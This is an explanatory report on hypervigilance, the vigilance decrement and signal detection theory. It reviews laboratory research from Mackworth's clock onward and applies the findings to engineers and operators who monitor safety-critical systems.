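# Hypervigilance in engineering teams and the reliability of safety-critical systems

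## What hypervigilance is and how error detection is measured

Vigilance is sustained readiness to notice rare and unpredictable signals. Hypervigilance is a lasting state of watching for threats more intensely than the task requires or the person can sustain. Nuclear control rooms, flight decks and software operations teams rely on people to watch for rare faults, and people who supervise AI systems now have much the same job. The demand for constant watchfulness may make some of them hypervigilant or tired, so that they catch fewer faults.

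*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth took up a commission in 1943 to find out why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and recreated them in a laboratory, where observers watched a clock-like hand move around a blank white background and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as the session went on, a decline that psychologists now call the vigilance decrement.

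The man at the radar might have become less able to tell a submarine's echo from clutter, or less willing to report an echo he was unsure of. He might also have been looking elsewhere, or have slept badly. An order to be more alert would help with some of these problems and probably not with others, so it matters how the terms are defined and what the experiments measured.

### Vigilance, hypervigilance and chronic unease

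Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, accept the dictionary definition of vigilance as being "alertly watchful especially to avoid danger", and they doubt that researchers on human performance disagree much about it. Hemmerich and colleagues see more confusion because so many authors use the word interchangeably with arousal, alertness or sustained attention. Both views seem fair, since people who study monitoring tasks mostly understand one another, but misunderstandings arise when neurologists or psychiatrists join the discussion.

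Hemmerich and colleagues draw distinctions that are useful for engineering work. Arousal is how awake and reactive the body is, and alertness is the mental readiness that goes with it. Neither is directed at anything in particular, whereas vigilance involves monitoring something for a particular kind of event. Sustained attention also has an object but takes more continuous processing. In their example, driving on a long empty highway calls for vigilance, while driving in city traffic at rush hour calls for sustained attention. Similarly, an engineer watching a quiet dashboard on a Sunday is doing a vigilance task, but the same engineer in the middle of an outage is not, so findings about the first situation don't necessarily apply to the second.

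In psychiatry, hypervigilance is a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014), a reprint of the criteria by the US health agency SAMHSA, lists it among six changes in arousal and reactivity, along with exaggerated startle, problems with concentration and disturbed sleep. A diagnosis requires at least two of the six, as well as other groups of symptoms, exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and a duration of more than a month. An engineer who is jumpy after a bad outage does not necessarily have PTSD.

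*Neurobiological Alterations in Females With PTSD*, a systematic review, defines hypervigilance as constant awareness of one's surroundings, even in situations one knows to be safe. In *Towards A Better Understanding of Hypervigilance in Combat Veterans*, Cameron and Mamon (2019) describe veterans who scan their surroundings, look for the entrances and exits of crowded places and keep checking things. An assaulted police officer in *I don’t want to be a victim again* described looking for hazards and the way out whenever they entered a room, on duty or off.

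In *Exploring the Function of Selective Attention and Hypervigilance for Threat in Anxiety*, Richards, Benson and colleagues (2013) distinguish hypervigilance from selective attention to threat. In selective attention, an anxious person focuses on a threat that is already present and is slow to disengage from it. In hypervigilance, the person spreads attention widely or scans with many eye movements, whether or not a threat is present. Richards and colleagues argue that this improves the detection of threats but also makes the person more distractible by threats unrelated to the task. Their evidence comes from anxious people in laboratory tasks, so it gives a reason to expect both effects among engineers but doesn't show how large either would be. Hypervigilance may also sustain itself. In *The Impact of Hypervigilance*, Kimble, Boxwala and colleagues (2013) take up the argument that watching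 for threats draws attention to possible threats, which raises anxiety and leads to more watching.

Decision researchers use "hypervigilance" for a much shorter state. In 1977 Irving Janis and Leon Mann published a model of how people cope with hard choices under stress. *Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy Following Prenatal Diagnosis*, which applies the model to medical decisions, describes the hypervigilant decision-maker as someone who faces imminent danger with little time and takes whatever option looks best without examining the consequences. Flin, in *Enhancing Safety Performance*, lists the symptoms as near-panic, preoccupation with the threatened losses, impulsive action, wavering, and simple, repetitive thinking. Janis and Mann also use "vigilance" differently, to mean a careful search through the alternatives under moderate stress rather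 than waiting for rare signals. Psychologists now measure both as personal styles with the Melbourne Decision-making Questionnaire. *Assessing key soft skills in organizational contexts*, which uses the questionnaire's 22 items, describes hypervigilance as a frantic search for solutions, often under a sense of time pressure.

An operator who grabs the first procedure that looks right when an alarm sounds is hypervigilant in Janis and Mann's sense, even if the operator was relaxed for the whole shift before it. The two usages already conflict in policing. Junger points out in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that American police training uses "hypervigilance" to mean awareness of a potentially dangerous situation, while researchers use it to mean panic that often leads to regrettable decisions.

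In risk management, chronic unease is a wariness towards risk that wears off when nothing bad happens for a long time. The psychologist James Reason introduced the term in 1997, and the concept grew out of research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, found only nine articles that described it and drew five components from them: pessimism, a propensity to worry, vigilance, flexible thinking, and "requisite imagination", which is the ability to anticipate what might go wrong. Vigilance is thus one component of chronic unease, and a manager can have the others without monitoring a display.

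Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector. Flin reports that the managers described chronic unease as having good effects on safety, mixed effects on their teams, and bad effects on the business and on themselves. These are the managers' own accounts and are not backed by accident figures. Flin suggests that the best level of unease lies between complacency and disabling anxiety, on a curve whose shape she takes from Janis and Mann. Nobody has yet measured where that level is. She also points out that a very anxious manager may be anxious because the risks really are out of control.

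From here on, *hypervigilance* means the lasting state of heightened watchfulness defined at the outset. This definition includes the persistence and scanning found in the clinical usage but doesn't imply an illness, and it excludes Janis and Mann's hurried search. Hardly anyone has measured this state in engineers. Most studies of people at work measured ordinary vigilance, fatigue or stress, and this report uses those terms when describing their results.

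### Hits, misses and false alarms

A person who checks items for faults can report a real fault (a hit), fail to report one (a miss), report a fault where there is none (a false alarm), or let a sound item pass. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the person reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of *sound* items that the person reports, and people often confuse it with the share of reports that are false.

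The difference is large when faults are rare. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The inspector catches 8 faults, misses 2, and raises about 50 false alarms among the 990 sound items. Only 8 of the roughly 58 reports are true, so a colleague who follows up every report will find nothing wrong about six times out of seven, even though the inspector judged 95% of the sound items correctly.

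### Sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate depends on two separate things: how well the inspector can tell faulty items from sound ones, and how readily the inspector reports. Signal detection theory pulls them apart. In the primer that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give, each item produces some amount of evidence for a fault. Sound items produce less on average and faulty items more, but both vary, so the picture is two overlapping bell curves along a line. The inspector sets a cut-off on that line and reports everything above it. The distance between the peaks of the curves is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), and the position of the cut-off is the criterion, c:

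d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. For the inspector, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ = 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49 and c = −½ × (0.842 − 1.645) ≈ 0.40. A d′ of zero would mean the inspector was guessing. A c of zero would put the cut-off halfway between the two peaks, and a c of 0.40 means this inspector needs somewhat more evidence than that before speaking up. The formulas assume that the two curves have the same width, which may not be true of real data.

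The distinction confused specialists at first. According to Klein and Feltmate, a participant at a 1961 symposium reported that his observers had more hits and fewer false alarms after a day's practice, and he thought their criteria had become stricter. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed, explaining that a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. If hits rise while false alarms fall, the signal and noise curves have moved apart, which means the observers have become better at telling signals from noise.

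The table below shows results for four inspectors checking the same 1,000 items. The first is the inspector from the example, and the figures for the others come from the formulas.

| Inspector | d′ | c | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.49 | 0.40 | 8 | about 50 | 1 in 7 |
| Readier to report | 2.49 | 0.00 | 9 | about 106 | 1 in 13 |
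| More reluctant to report | 2.49 | 1.00 | 6 | about 12 | 1 in 3 |
| Less able to see faults | 1.29 | 0.40 | 6 | about 146 | 1 in 26 |

The last two inspectors catch the same six faults, but one needs encouragement to report doubtful items, while the other needs a rest, better light or a clearer display. A record of only the faults caught cannot distinguish between them. Skinner and Giesbrecht criticize much of the vigilance literature for this problem and add that many monitoring tasks produce almost no false alarms. When the false-alarm rate starts near zero, it has almost no room to fall, so a growing reluctance to report is hard to tell from a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate suggest that the observer may also have stopped attending to the display for a while. Hits and false alarms then both disappear, which can look in the data like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

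When faults are rare, trying to be accurate is enough to raise the criterion. If the inspector in the example wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, the best cut-off would be at a c of about 1.85. The inspector would then raise about one false alarm and catch fewer than three of the ten faults. In a dangerous system a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so this cut-off would be too high.

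In a theory reviewed by Richards and colleagues, Karin Mogg and Brendan Bradley propose that anxious people have a lower threshold for labelling an ambiguous stimulus as threatening. In the terms used here, that looks like a lower criterion. An engineer on edge may therefore catch more faults without being any better at seeing them, as in the second row of the table, where catching a ninth fault comes with 56 more false alarms. An experiment would have to find a higher d′ to show that heightened watchfulness improves detection.

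### Kinds of fatigue

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, and people use the one word for the results of quite different causes.

Time on task is the length of the current stretch of work. Its effects can appear within half an hour in someone well rested, and a break or a change of task can relieve them. Coffee and a walk may mask the effects of lost sleep for a time, but only sleep reverses them. Time of day acts through the body's daily clock, so someone who slept well in the afternoon may still be less alert at four in the morning. Accumulated workload comes from weeks of long shifts, night-time calls or unfinished incidents, and one good night's sleep may not be enough to recover from it.

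An engineer three hours into a shift, at four in the morning, on the sixth night of an on-call week, is subject to all of these at once. If that engineer misses a warning, the incident record will probably say "fatigue", and a manager won't be able to tell from it whether to rotate people more often, move the shift or hire someone. Research has the same problem. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study with air traffic controllers, notes that most vigilance research altered arousal by using subjects who had lost sleep, had sleep disorders or were taking sedatives. Such experiments show how sleepy people behave, but they are weaker evidence about rested people who have been watching for too long.

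Hypervigilance adds a complication because the psychiatric criteria list it alongside disturbed sleep and poor concentration. A constantly watchful engineer may well miss faults because the watchfulness has led to lost sleep.

### What a human check adds to a system's reliability

For a fault to get past a human check, it has to occur and the checker has to miss it:

P(undetected fault) = P(fault) × P(miss, given a fault)

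In the example, this is 1% × 20% = 0.2%, or 2 missed faults in 1,000 items. Halving the miss rate reduces missed faults by as much as halving the number of faults.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss 20% × 20%, or 4%, of faults. Usually both miss more than 4%, because some faults are hard for everybody, which makes the second reviewer more than 20% likely to miss a fault that the first has missed.

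Suppose that one fault in ten is invisible to any reviewer, perhaps because they all work from the same wrong diagram. Each reviewer misses those and about 11% of the others, which still comes to 20% overall. Two reviewers together now miss the invisible 10% plus about 1%, or 11% in total, whereas multiplying their miss rates would give 4%. A third reviewer lowers the total only to about 10%, whereas multiplication would give 0.8%. More generally, if each reviewer misses a share m of the faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that two reviewers both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). In this example ρ is about 0.44.

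Sharing diagrams can lead reviewers to miss the same errors, and working the same hours may do so too. In *Team performance on monitoring tasks*, Ilgen, Hollenbeck and colleagues (1995) put 20 teams of four through two three-hour sessions at a simulated naval command post and found the vigilance decrement there too. Teammates who start a watch together may therefore lose vigilance at the same time. A second reviewer who starts fresh, uses different tools and hasn't seen the first reviewer's verdict should miss fewer of the same errors.

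The second reviewer also raises or lowers the number of false alarms, depending on how the two reports are combined. If one report is enough to stop the work, two independent reviewers with the example's rates catch 96% of faults and raise about 97 false alarms instead of 50. If both must agree, the false alarms drop to two or three, but the pair catches 64% of faults, fewer than either reviewer would alone.

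Another weakness of the product is that its two factors are not independent, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose a team improves its engineering and cuts faults from 10 per 1,000 items to 1, and the checkers, who now rarely see a fault, go from missing 20% of them to missing 40%. Undetected faults fall from 2 per 1,000 items to 0.4, so a tenfold reduction in faults produces only a fivefold reduction in undetected faults.

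## Laboratory experiments on long monitoring tasks

A checker's miss rate depends on how long they have been watching as well as on how rare the faults are. Norman Mackworth first measured the effect of watching time in a laboratory, and psychologists have argued about its cause ever since.

### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's clock test, a hand moved one step each second, and the observer, alone in the room, had to press a key at every double step. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) revisits Mackworth's 1948 paper on the test. Shalev gives the signal rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, at most one step in a hundred was a signal.

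Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, reports that observers working for up to two hours did considerably better in the first half-hour than in any later one. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, from the National Academies Press, puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower fall afterward. Mackworth found the same pattern with a simulated radar screen and with a series of tones in which a few lasted too long, so eye fatigue can't fully explain the decline. Records of submarine patrols showed a similar drop.

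In later experiments, performance usually stopped declining after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15. Very demanding tasks can bring on the decline within a few minutes. Someone on a two-hour watch therefore spends most of it at the lower level of performance, and would still spend about half of a one-hour watch at that level.

### Breaks, feedback and exhortation

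Mackworth then looked for ways to prevent the decline. When two men alternated half-hour turns, each came back to the clock at full efficiency, so whatever causes the decline wears off quickly with rest. Telling the observer over a loudspeaker after each signal whether he had caught or missed it kept detection up for the whole two hours, with the tones as well as with the clock. Benzedrine, an amphetamine, also prevented the decline, while dummy tablets had no effect.

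Urging observers to be more alert had mixed results. In one condition, a caller telephoned the observers after an hour and asked them to do even better. Their detection rate returned to its full level but fell again within about half an hour. In another condition, a second display showed an aircraft that entered a "danger zone" after an hour, and observers were told to be especially alert while it was there. Their detection rate declined just as it did for observers without special instructions.

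Broadbent treats the telephone call as a kind of motivation. Klein and Feltmate count it as an interruption and conclude that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Because the call both motivated and interrupted the observers, Mackworth's result can't show which explanation is right, but a later experiment supports the interruption. Observers who stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less, both in the signals they caught and in how quickly they responded to a light. If the interruption explains the result, a manager who asks for extra care at the start of a shift should expect little benefit, because the request is more like the danger-zone briefing than the telephone call.

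Observers also do better with someone else in the room. The psychologist D. C. Fraser ran the clock test for another purpose, found no decline in performance, and guessed that his presence was the reason. He then compared how observers did with and without him in the room, using a different task in which they looked for a circle of unusual size. They did much better when he was there.

### Stricter criterion or lost sensitivity

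From 1963, psychologists used signal detection theory to test whether observers lose sensitivity during a watch or set a stricter criterion, and they reached opposite answers in the same year.

Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory concluded that observers set a stricter criterion as time goes on but that their sensitivity doesn't change. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's first experiment was an odd basis for this conclusion, because its observers didn't catch fewer signals over time. In a better experiment in 1965, a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and a few flashes were slightly brighter. After every flash, the observers said whether it was a bright one and whether they were sure. Their confidence answers made it possible to estimate sensitivity (d′) at several criteria instead of one, and again it did not fall.

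Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved smoothly, with a brief pause as the signal. *Signal Detection and Decision Interval* (1965) reports a similar experiment in which the pauses lasted a quarter of a second or less. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell even when they told the observers how the signals were distributed. It also fell when the observers had to choose which of several intervals contained the signal, a method that makes their readiness to report a signal irrelevant.

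Jane Mackworth and Taylor saw sensitivity fall in both easy and hard versions of their task. Klein and Feltmate therefore think it very unlikely that sensitivity falls only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments, as Broadbent and Gregory suggested it might. In later work, Jane Mackworth used brighter flashes as the signals and found that sensitivity (d′) fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. When she compared her smooth clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one, sensitivity fell only with the smooth clock. The decline in detections that started the field may therefore have been mostly a growing reluctance to report signals.

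In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman distinguished tasks that present all the necessary information at once from tasks that require observers to compare each event with a remembered standard. In his experiment, some people listened to bursts of noise for a tone hidden in one of them. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which required remembering its usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if people needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only for the people who relied on memory at the fast rate.

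Under Parasuraman's rule, an engineer who watches a scrolling graph for a slight departure from normal is probably at greater risk of a real loss of sensitivity than one who looks for a red light on a panel, especially if the graph updates fast.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 and found that sensitivity declined in most of the 138 experimental conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline. The average effect was large by the usual standards of psychology, at 0.71 in units based on the variation within each study. Earlier reviewers had found the opposite. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded in the 1970s that observers' criterion consistently became stricter over time, and that when d′ did fall by a statistically reliable amount, it fell by about 20%.

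### How a floor in false alarms misleads

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of the newer reports of lost sensitivity were artefacts, produced because false-alarm rates started too close to zero to fall.

Some invented figures show how large the error can be. An observer with a true d′ of 4 looks at 75 non-signals in each block of a test. At first the criterion c is 1.0, which means that the observer catches 84% of the signals and raises a false alarm about once in 740 non-signals. Later c rises to 1.5, hits drop to 69%, and false alarms become rarer still. The experimenter will most probably record none in either block. A false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z-value, so researchers usually substitute a small number such as 1%. The formula then gives:

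first block: d′ = z(84%) − z(1%) = 1.00 + 2.33 = 3.33

later block: d′ = z(69%) − z(1%) = 0.50 + 2.33 = 2.83

Sensitivity appears to have dropped by 0.5, although it did not change, and the formula for c gives a rise of 0.25 instead of the true 0.5.

Thomson and colleagues tested the idea with lures, which are non-signals that resemble the signals enough to fool people occasionally. Participants read a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for the second group they included lures that named animals without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers calculated d′ from all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they used only the targets and lures, where false alarms were common enough to count, they still found the stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity.

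This is good evidence that the artefact occurs, but it doesn't explain every reported loss. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the methods in a published reply, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. Thomson and colleagues' criticism applies best to short, easy modern tasks. Jane Mackworth and Taylor recorded many false alarms in most of their conditions, and Parasuraman collected confidence ratings in his experiment with sounds, so a floor effect doesn't explain their results well.

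Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed a different remedy, a task in which people watch a stream of images and pick out the few that stay on the screen slightly longer. Observers begin to miss targets within about three minutes, so researchers can reproduce the decline several times in one session. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a version in which one image in ten lasted 2,040 milliseconds and the others 1,640. Participants had to judge every image as short or long, so the researchers could separate a wrong answer from no answer. Over blocks of about five minutes, both hits and false alarms fell and c (reluctance to report a target) rose, but d′ (ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. The work is a conference poster and uses just one task, but its method avoids the usual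 weakness.

### Stretches of inattention

Two American researchers, Jerison and Pickett, first suggested in 1963 that observers stop paying attention for stretches. During these lapses, an observer may look away, doze or think about something else, and reports nothing.

People's reports of their own attention fit this account. In *Individual Differences in Performance on an Auditory Vigilance Task*, Belton (1958) had students listen for 48 minutes to digits read out once a second and write down any run of three different digits in the order odd, even, odd. Detection fell over the session. Afterwards the students answered 38 questions about what they had been doing, and those who admitted to not listening tended to have caught fewer runs. However, they answered after a dull and difficult test, so some who did badly may have been looking for an excuse.

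A better way to detect inattention is to vary the strength of the signals. Observers who have lost sensitivity will mostly miss more of the weak signals, while those who weren't attending will miss strong ones too, so the share of strong signals missed gives an estimate of how often attention lapses. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied it to data from a large earlier study that had seemed to show lost sensitivity, and found more lapses instead. By 2026 McCarley and colleagues had reported changes in bias, lapses and guesses "but not sensitivity". Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite that study as an example for future work.

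The choice of statistic also matters. Some researchers use A′, an alternative to d′ that is supposed to avoid assumptions about normal distributions. McCarley's simulations show that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from the middle, even if true sensitivity is constant. Klein and Feltmate reported a small fall in A′, from about 0.905 to 0.886, which they now treat with caution.

The stricter criterion has the best support, since nearly every method detects it, followed by lapses. A true loss of sensitivity probably occurs in some fast tasks that rely on memory, but it is less common than the 1995 meta-analysis suggested. This is mildly encouraging for engineering teams, because someone who still sees faults but hesitates to report them may respond to a change in the reporting rules.

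### Explanations of the decline

According to resource depletion theory, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which only rest can restore. Its supporters point out that detection falls more steeply when signals are harder to tell from the background, and that people say they feel stressed and tired after a session. The theory predicts that encouragement or feedback may raise overall performance, but that performance will still decline at the same rate.

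Thomson and colleagues propose instead that the supply of attention stays constant but people lose control over how they divide it, so more and more of it drifts to other thoughts. If so, mind-wandering should increase as detection falls. Lupiáñez and colleagues report that Schwartzman and colleagues found this pattern, even over short periods.

Kurzban and colleagues attribute the decline to opportunity cost. Attending to a dull display means giving up other uses of attention, such as planning the weekend, and these alternatives become more appealing the longer nothing happens on the display. If so, payment or interest in the task should reduce the decline even without rest. Several studies have found that rewards improve vigilance, and Drody and colleagues found that more motivated people turned to other media less and maintained their performance better.

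A fourth explanation is that people's expectations change during a watch. At the start, they usually overestimate how often signals will come. Once they learn the true rate, they report signals less often, until their reports are about as frequent as the signals. In an analysis of 30 published studies, the psychologist A. Craig found strong support for this matching. Matching explains well why people adopt a stricter criterion, but it doesn't explain why they would miss an obvious signal. It also doesn't explain why half an hour's rest should help, unless people forget the true rate during the break.

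Keeping people's hands busy evidently does not prevent the decline, though boredom also seems a natural explanation for it. In 1956, Whittenburg and colleagues had observers in the clock test press one key for every ordinary step and another for every double step. The observers were busy all the time, but their performance declined like everyone else's.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to tell some of these theories apart by giving people two jobs at once. In two experiments, 123 participants steered in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to some stimuli and ignoring others. The decline should be worst with fast stimuli if overload causes it, and with slow stimuli if too little stimulation does. If people are weighing costs and benefits, one job should improve as the other gets worse. Different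 measures showed different patterns, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three theories were partly right. They may well be, but theories that together allow nearly any pattern are hard to refute.

### A test with feedback

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the depletion theory more stringently in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Telling people how well they are doing doesn't give them any rest, so if it slows the decline in vigilance, depletion is very unlikely to be the cause.

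In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each, a little over a second apart, and pressed the space bar whenever they saw a zero rather than a D or a backward D. The task took nine minutes and had five blocks, each with 90 characters, 15 of them zeros. During a ten-second pause after each block, one group saw only a countdown, while the other also saw a score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well the students distinguished zeros from the other characters, fell by 0.17 per block without the score and by 0.03 with it.

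The effect of feedback is smaller than these slopes suggest. The students with feedback improved after seeing their first score, and this early jump hides part of their later decline. From the second block to the fifth, sensitivity fell by about half a standard deviation without feedback and by about a quarter with it. The feedback group had also received scores and rankings on other tests earlier in the session, so something other than the feedback on this task may have motivated them.

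A second experiment with 99 students doubled the task to 18 minutes. Both groups lost sensitivity, but the group without feedback lost more than twice as much. The published coefficients imply declines of about 0.12 per block without feedback and 0.06 with it.

In Robison and colleagues' first experiment, false alarms rose slightly in the group without feedback, and in the second they rose overall. A stricter criterion can't make false alarms more frequent, so the students must have become worse at telling a zero from a D, or begun to press the bar at random more often. This is evidence against the false-alarm artefact here, although the replacement of zero rates with 1% is a reason to suspect it. The students' criteria also became stricter, sometimes by as much as their sensitivity changed, or more.

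In their third experiment, Robison and colleagues tested whether feedback works by motivating people or by helping them notice that they are slipping. The 281 students received feedback throughout the 18-minute task, only in the first half, or not at all. If feedback worked through motivation, removing it should undo the benefit, whereas the benefit of better self-monitoring should last. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because performance and motivation declined similarly in all three groups, with no benefit from feedback.

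The first two experiments used students in Texas and Arizona, at universities that admit 80 to 90 percent of applicants. Robison had since moved to another university, and the third experiment used students at Notre Dame, which admits 12 percent. The Notre Dame students scored more than one standard deviation higher on tests of abstract reasoning and did better on the monitoring task. When the researchers combined the data, they found that feedback helped the lower scorers considerably and the highest scorers hardly at all. They suggest that able people already keep track of their own performance. This is plausible, but they thought of it only after the experiment had failed, and the samples may have differed in other ways, so somebody needs to test it directly.

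The older literature is also mixed. Robison and colleagues list more than a dozen studies in which feedback improved vigilance and four in which it did not. Even false feedback helped in some studies. Feedback may therefore help by making people believe that someone is tracking their performance, much as Fraser's presence in the room helped his observers.

These results count against the simplest form of the depletion theory, and so does Mackworth's telephone call. After the call, people who had watched for an hour without a rest were suddenly back at full efficiency. Defenders can still say that feedback makes people draw more heavily on a shrinking supply. Both groups had the same ten-second pauses, so even if a pause refills the supply a little, the pauses alone can't explain why one group declined less. The results fit better with the idea that attention drifts away from a task that seems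 less and less worth the effort, although this doesn't explain the third experiment either. That experiment may be the most relevant of the three for a team of highly selected engineers, and it gives little reason to expect a running score to help much.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. The best-known evidence comes from *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. Participants searched for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, similar to an X-ray image of a packed suitcase. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

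The tool stayed in view until the participant answered, unlike the double step of Mackworth's clock, and it was equally easy to see however often it appeared. Participants had all the time they needed, but they gave up the search sooner when they rarely found anything.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the hand. People who have answered "no" dozens of times in a row get fast at it, and some see the target just after pressing the key. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues repeated their experiments with images of luggage the same year and reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that the effect was very robust. They attributed it to a shift in criterion with no change in sensitivity. The two findings are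 compatible if slips are common in simple displays and matter less in cluttered ones. Either way, letting people correct an answer takes little effort.

An older vigilance experiment supports the same conclusion. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds. The share of rows in which one disk was slightly larger than the others ranged from 2% to 36%. People produced more hits *and* more false alarms when larger disks were more common. People are more reluctant to report a signal when signals are rare, as one would expect if they are trying to make as few mistakes as possible.

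In both kinds of experiment, people do better after recent experience with frequent targets. The National Academies Press chapter describes several studies in which training with frequent signals improved later performance, whatever the signal rate during the test. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback kept the criterion at a useful level while targets were rare, though several other attempts to shift it failed. These results are part of the case for planting test faults.

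The low-prevalence effect also applies to Mackworth's results. At most one step in a hundred contained a signal, which is about the rate at which Wolfe's observers missed the most. If observers start a watch with practice on frequent signals and then see very few, the drop in frequency alone will make them more reluctant to report a signal, and a plot of hits against time will show a vigilance decrement.

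### Whether perfect vigilance is possible

In *The sustained attention paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) go further than most researchers and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. They say that attention rises and falls with rhythms in the brain, and that lapses occur even in soldiers and experienced meditators. They reject attempts to overcome these limits with training or willpower and would rather design systems that allow for them. Shalev similarly concludes from Mackworth's work that people cannot keep up their performance over long periods.

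The experiments support the modest part of this claim, that it is a mistake for an organisation to count on a person never to miss anything. Nobody has shown that a person can attend to a display for hours without a lapse, and good average results don't show it either. In some experiments that Broadbent describes, listeners didn't get worse during the session, but throughout it they needed sounds to be far louder than when they were expecting one.

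Sharpe and Tyndall also overstate the case when they write that attention declines rapidly whatever a person's expertise or motivation. Mackworth's observers maintained their detection rate for two hours when they were given feedback, and rewards have slowed the decline in several later studies. Fisk and Schneider found no decline in tasks that people had practised for several hundred trials, until they could recognise the target automatically. Teichner (1972) compared 37 vigilance studies with simple signals and found that the detection rate depended mainly on how well people did at the outset or before the test. Broadbent likewise notes that observers who made few mistakes early on the clock test showed little decline later.

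A monitoring job requires the operator to notice a signal before it is too late, which doesn't usually take perfect vigilance. If an operator's attention lapses for 10% of the time, in five-second spells, the operator will miss a one-second signal that begins in the first four seconds of a lapse. The probability of this is 10% × 4/5, or 8%. A signal that lasts longer than five seconds will outlast the lapse, so the operator may see it late but won't miss it because of the lapse.

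Experiments support this fairly well. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials and respond to any dangerous reading, which stayed on the dial until they did. They were no slower at the end of the session than at the beginning. Fraser found the usual decline in performance when each circle was visible for one second, but none when it was visible for more than two. The performance of Mackworth's observers hardly declined when the echo on the simulated radar screen was bright.

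Observers still got worse at finding the dim signals on that radar screen, even though each signal stayed visible for four seconds, probably because they had to search a large area and could look at only one part at a time. A longer signal thus helps most when the operator knows where to look. When J. A. Adams varied the brightness and duration of signals, he found a difference in overall performance but no reliable difference in the decline. Broadbent suspected that large differences between individuals had hidden a difference in the decline, since Adams had tested each condition on different people.

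Performance on complicated displays is harder to predict. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources, any of which could become active at any moment, and saw little or no decline over several hours. But their observers missed many signals throughout, so a steady detection rate over a long shift does not prove that the people on watch are catching most faults.

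## Experiments on whether heightened alertness improves detection

Mackworth's "danger zone" briefing was meant to make people more alert during a long watch. It didn't slow the decline in detection, but a briefing is a mild measure. Other experimenters have used unpleasant sounds, electric shocks, worry and time pressure, which are closer to the situation of an engineer who is afraid of missing the next outage.

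### Inducing hypervigilance

Kimble and colleagues induced hypervigilance in some of their 71 participants and tracked their eyes. The hypervigilant participants fixed their gaze on more points across a wider area and had larger pupils, a sign of bodily arousal. They did not report feeling more anxious, so the results only partly support the idea that watching for threats reinforces itself.

The results show where people looked, but not whether scanning more widely would have found more real faults. It might help when a fault is somewhere nobody expects. But more fixations in the same time leave less time for each, which is a disadvantage when the fault is faint and the engineer already knows where to look.

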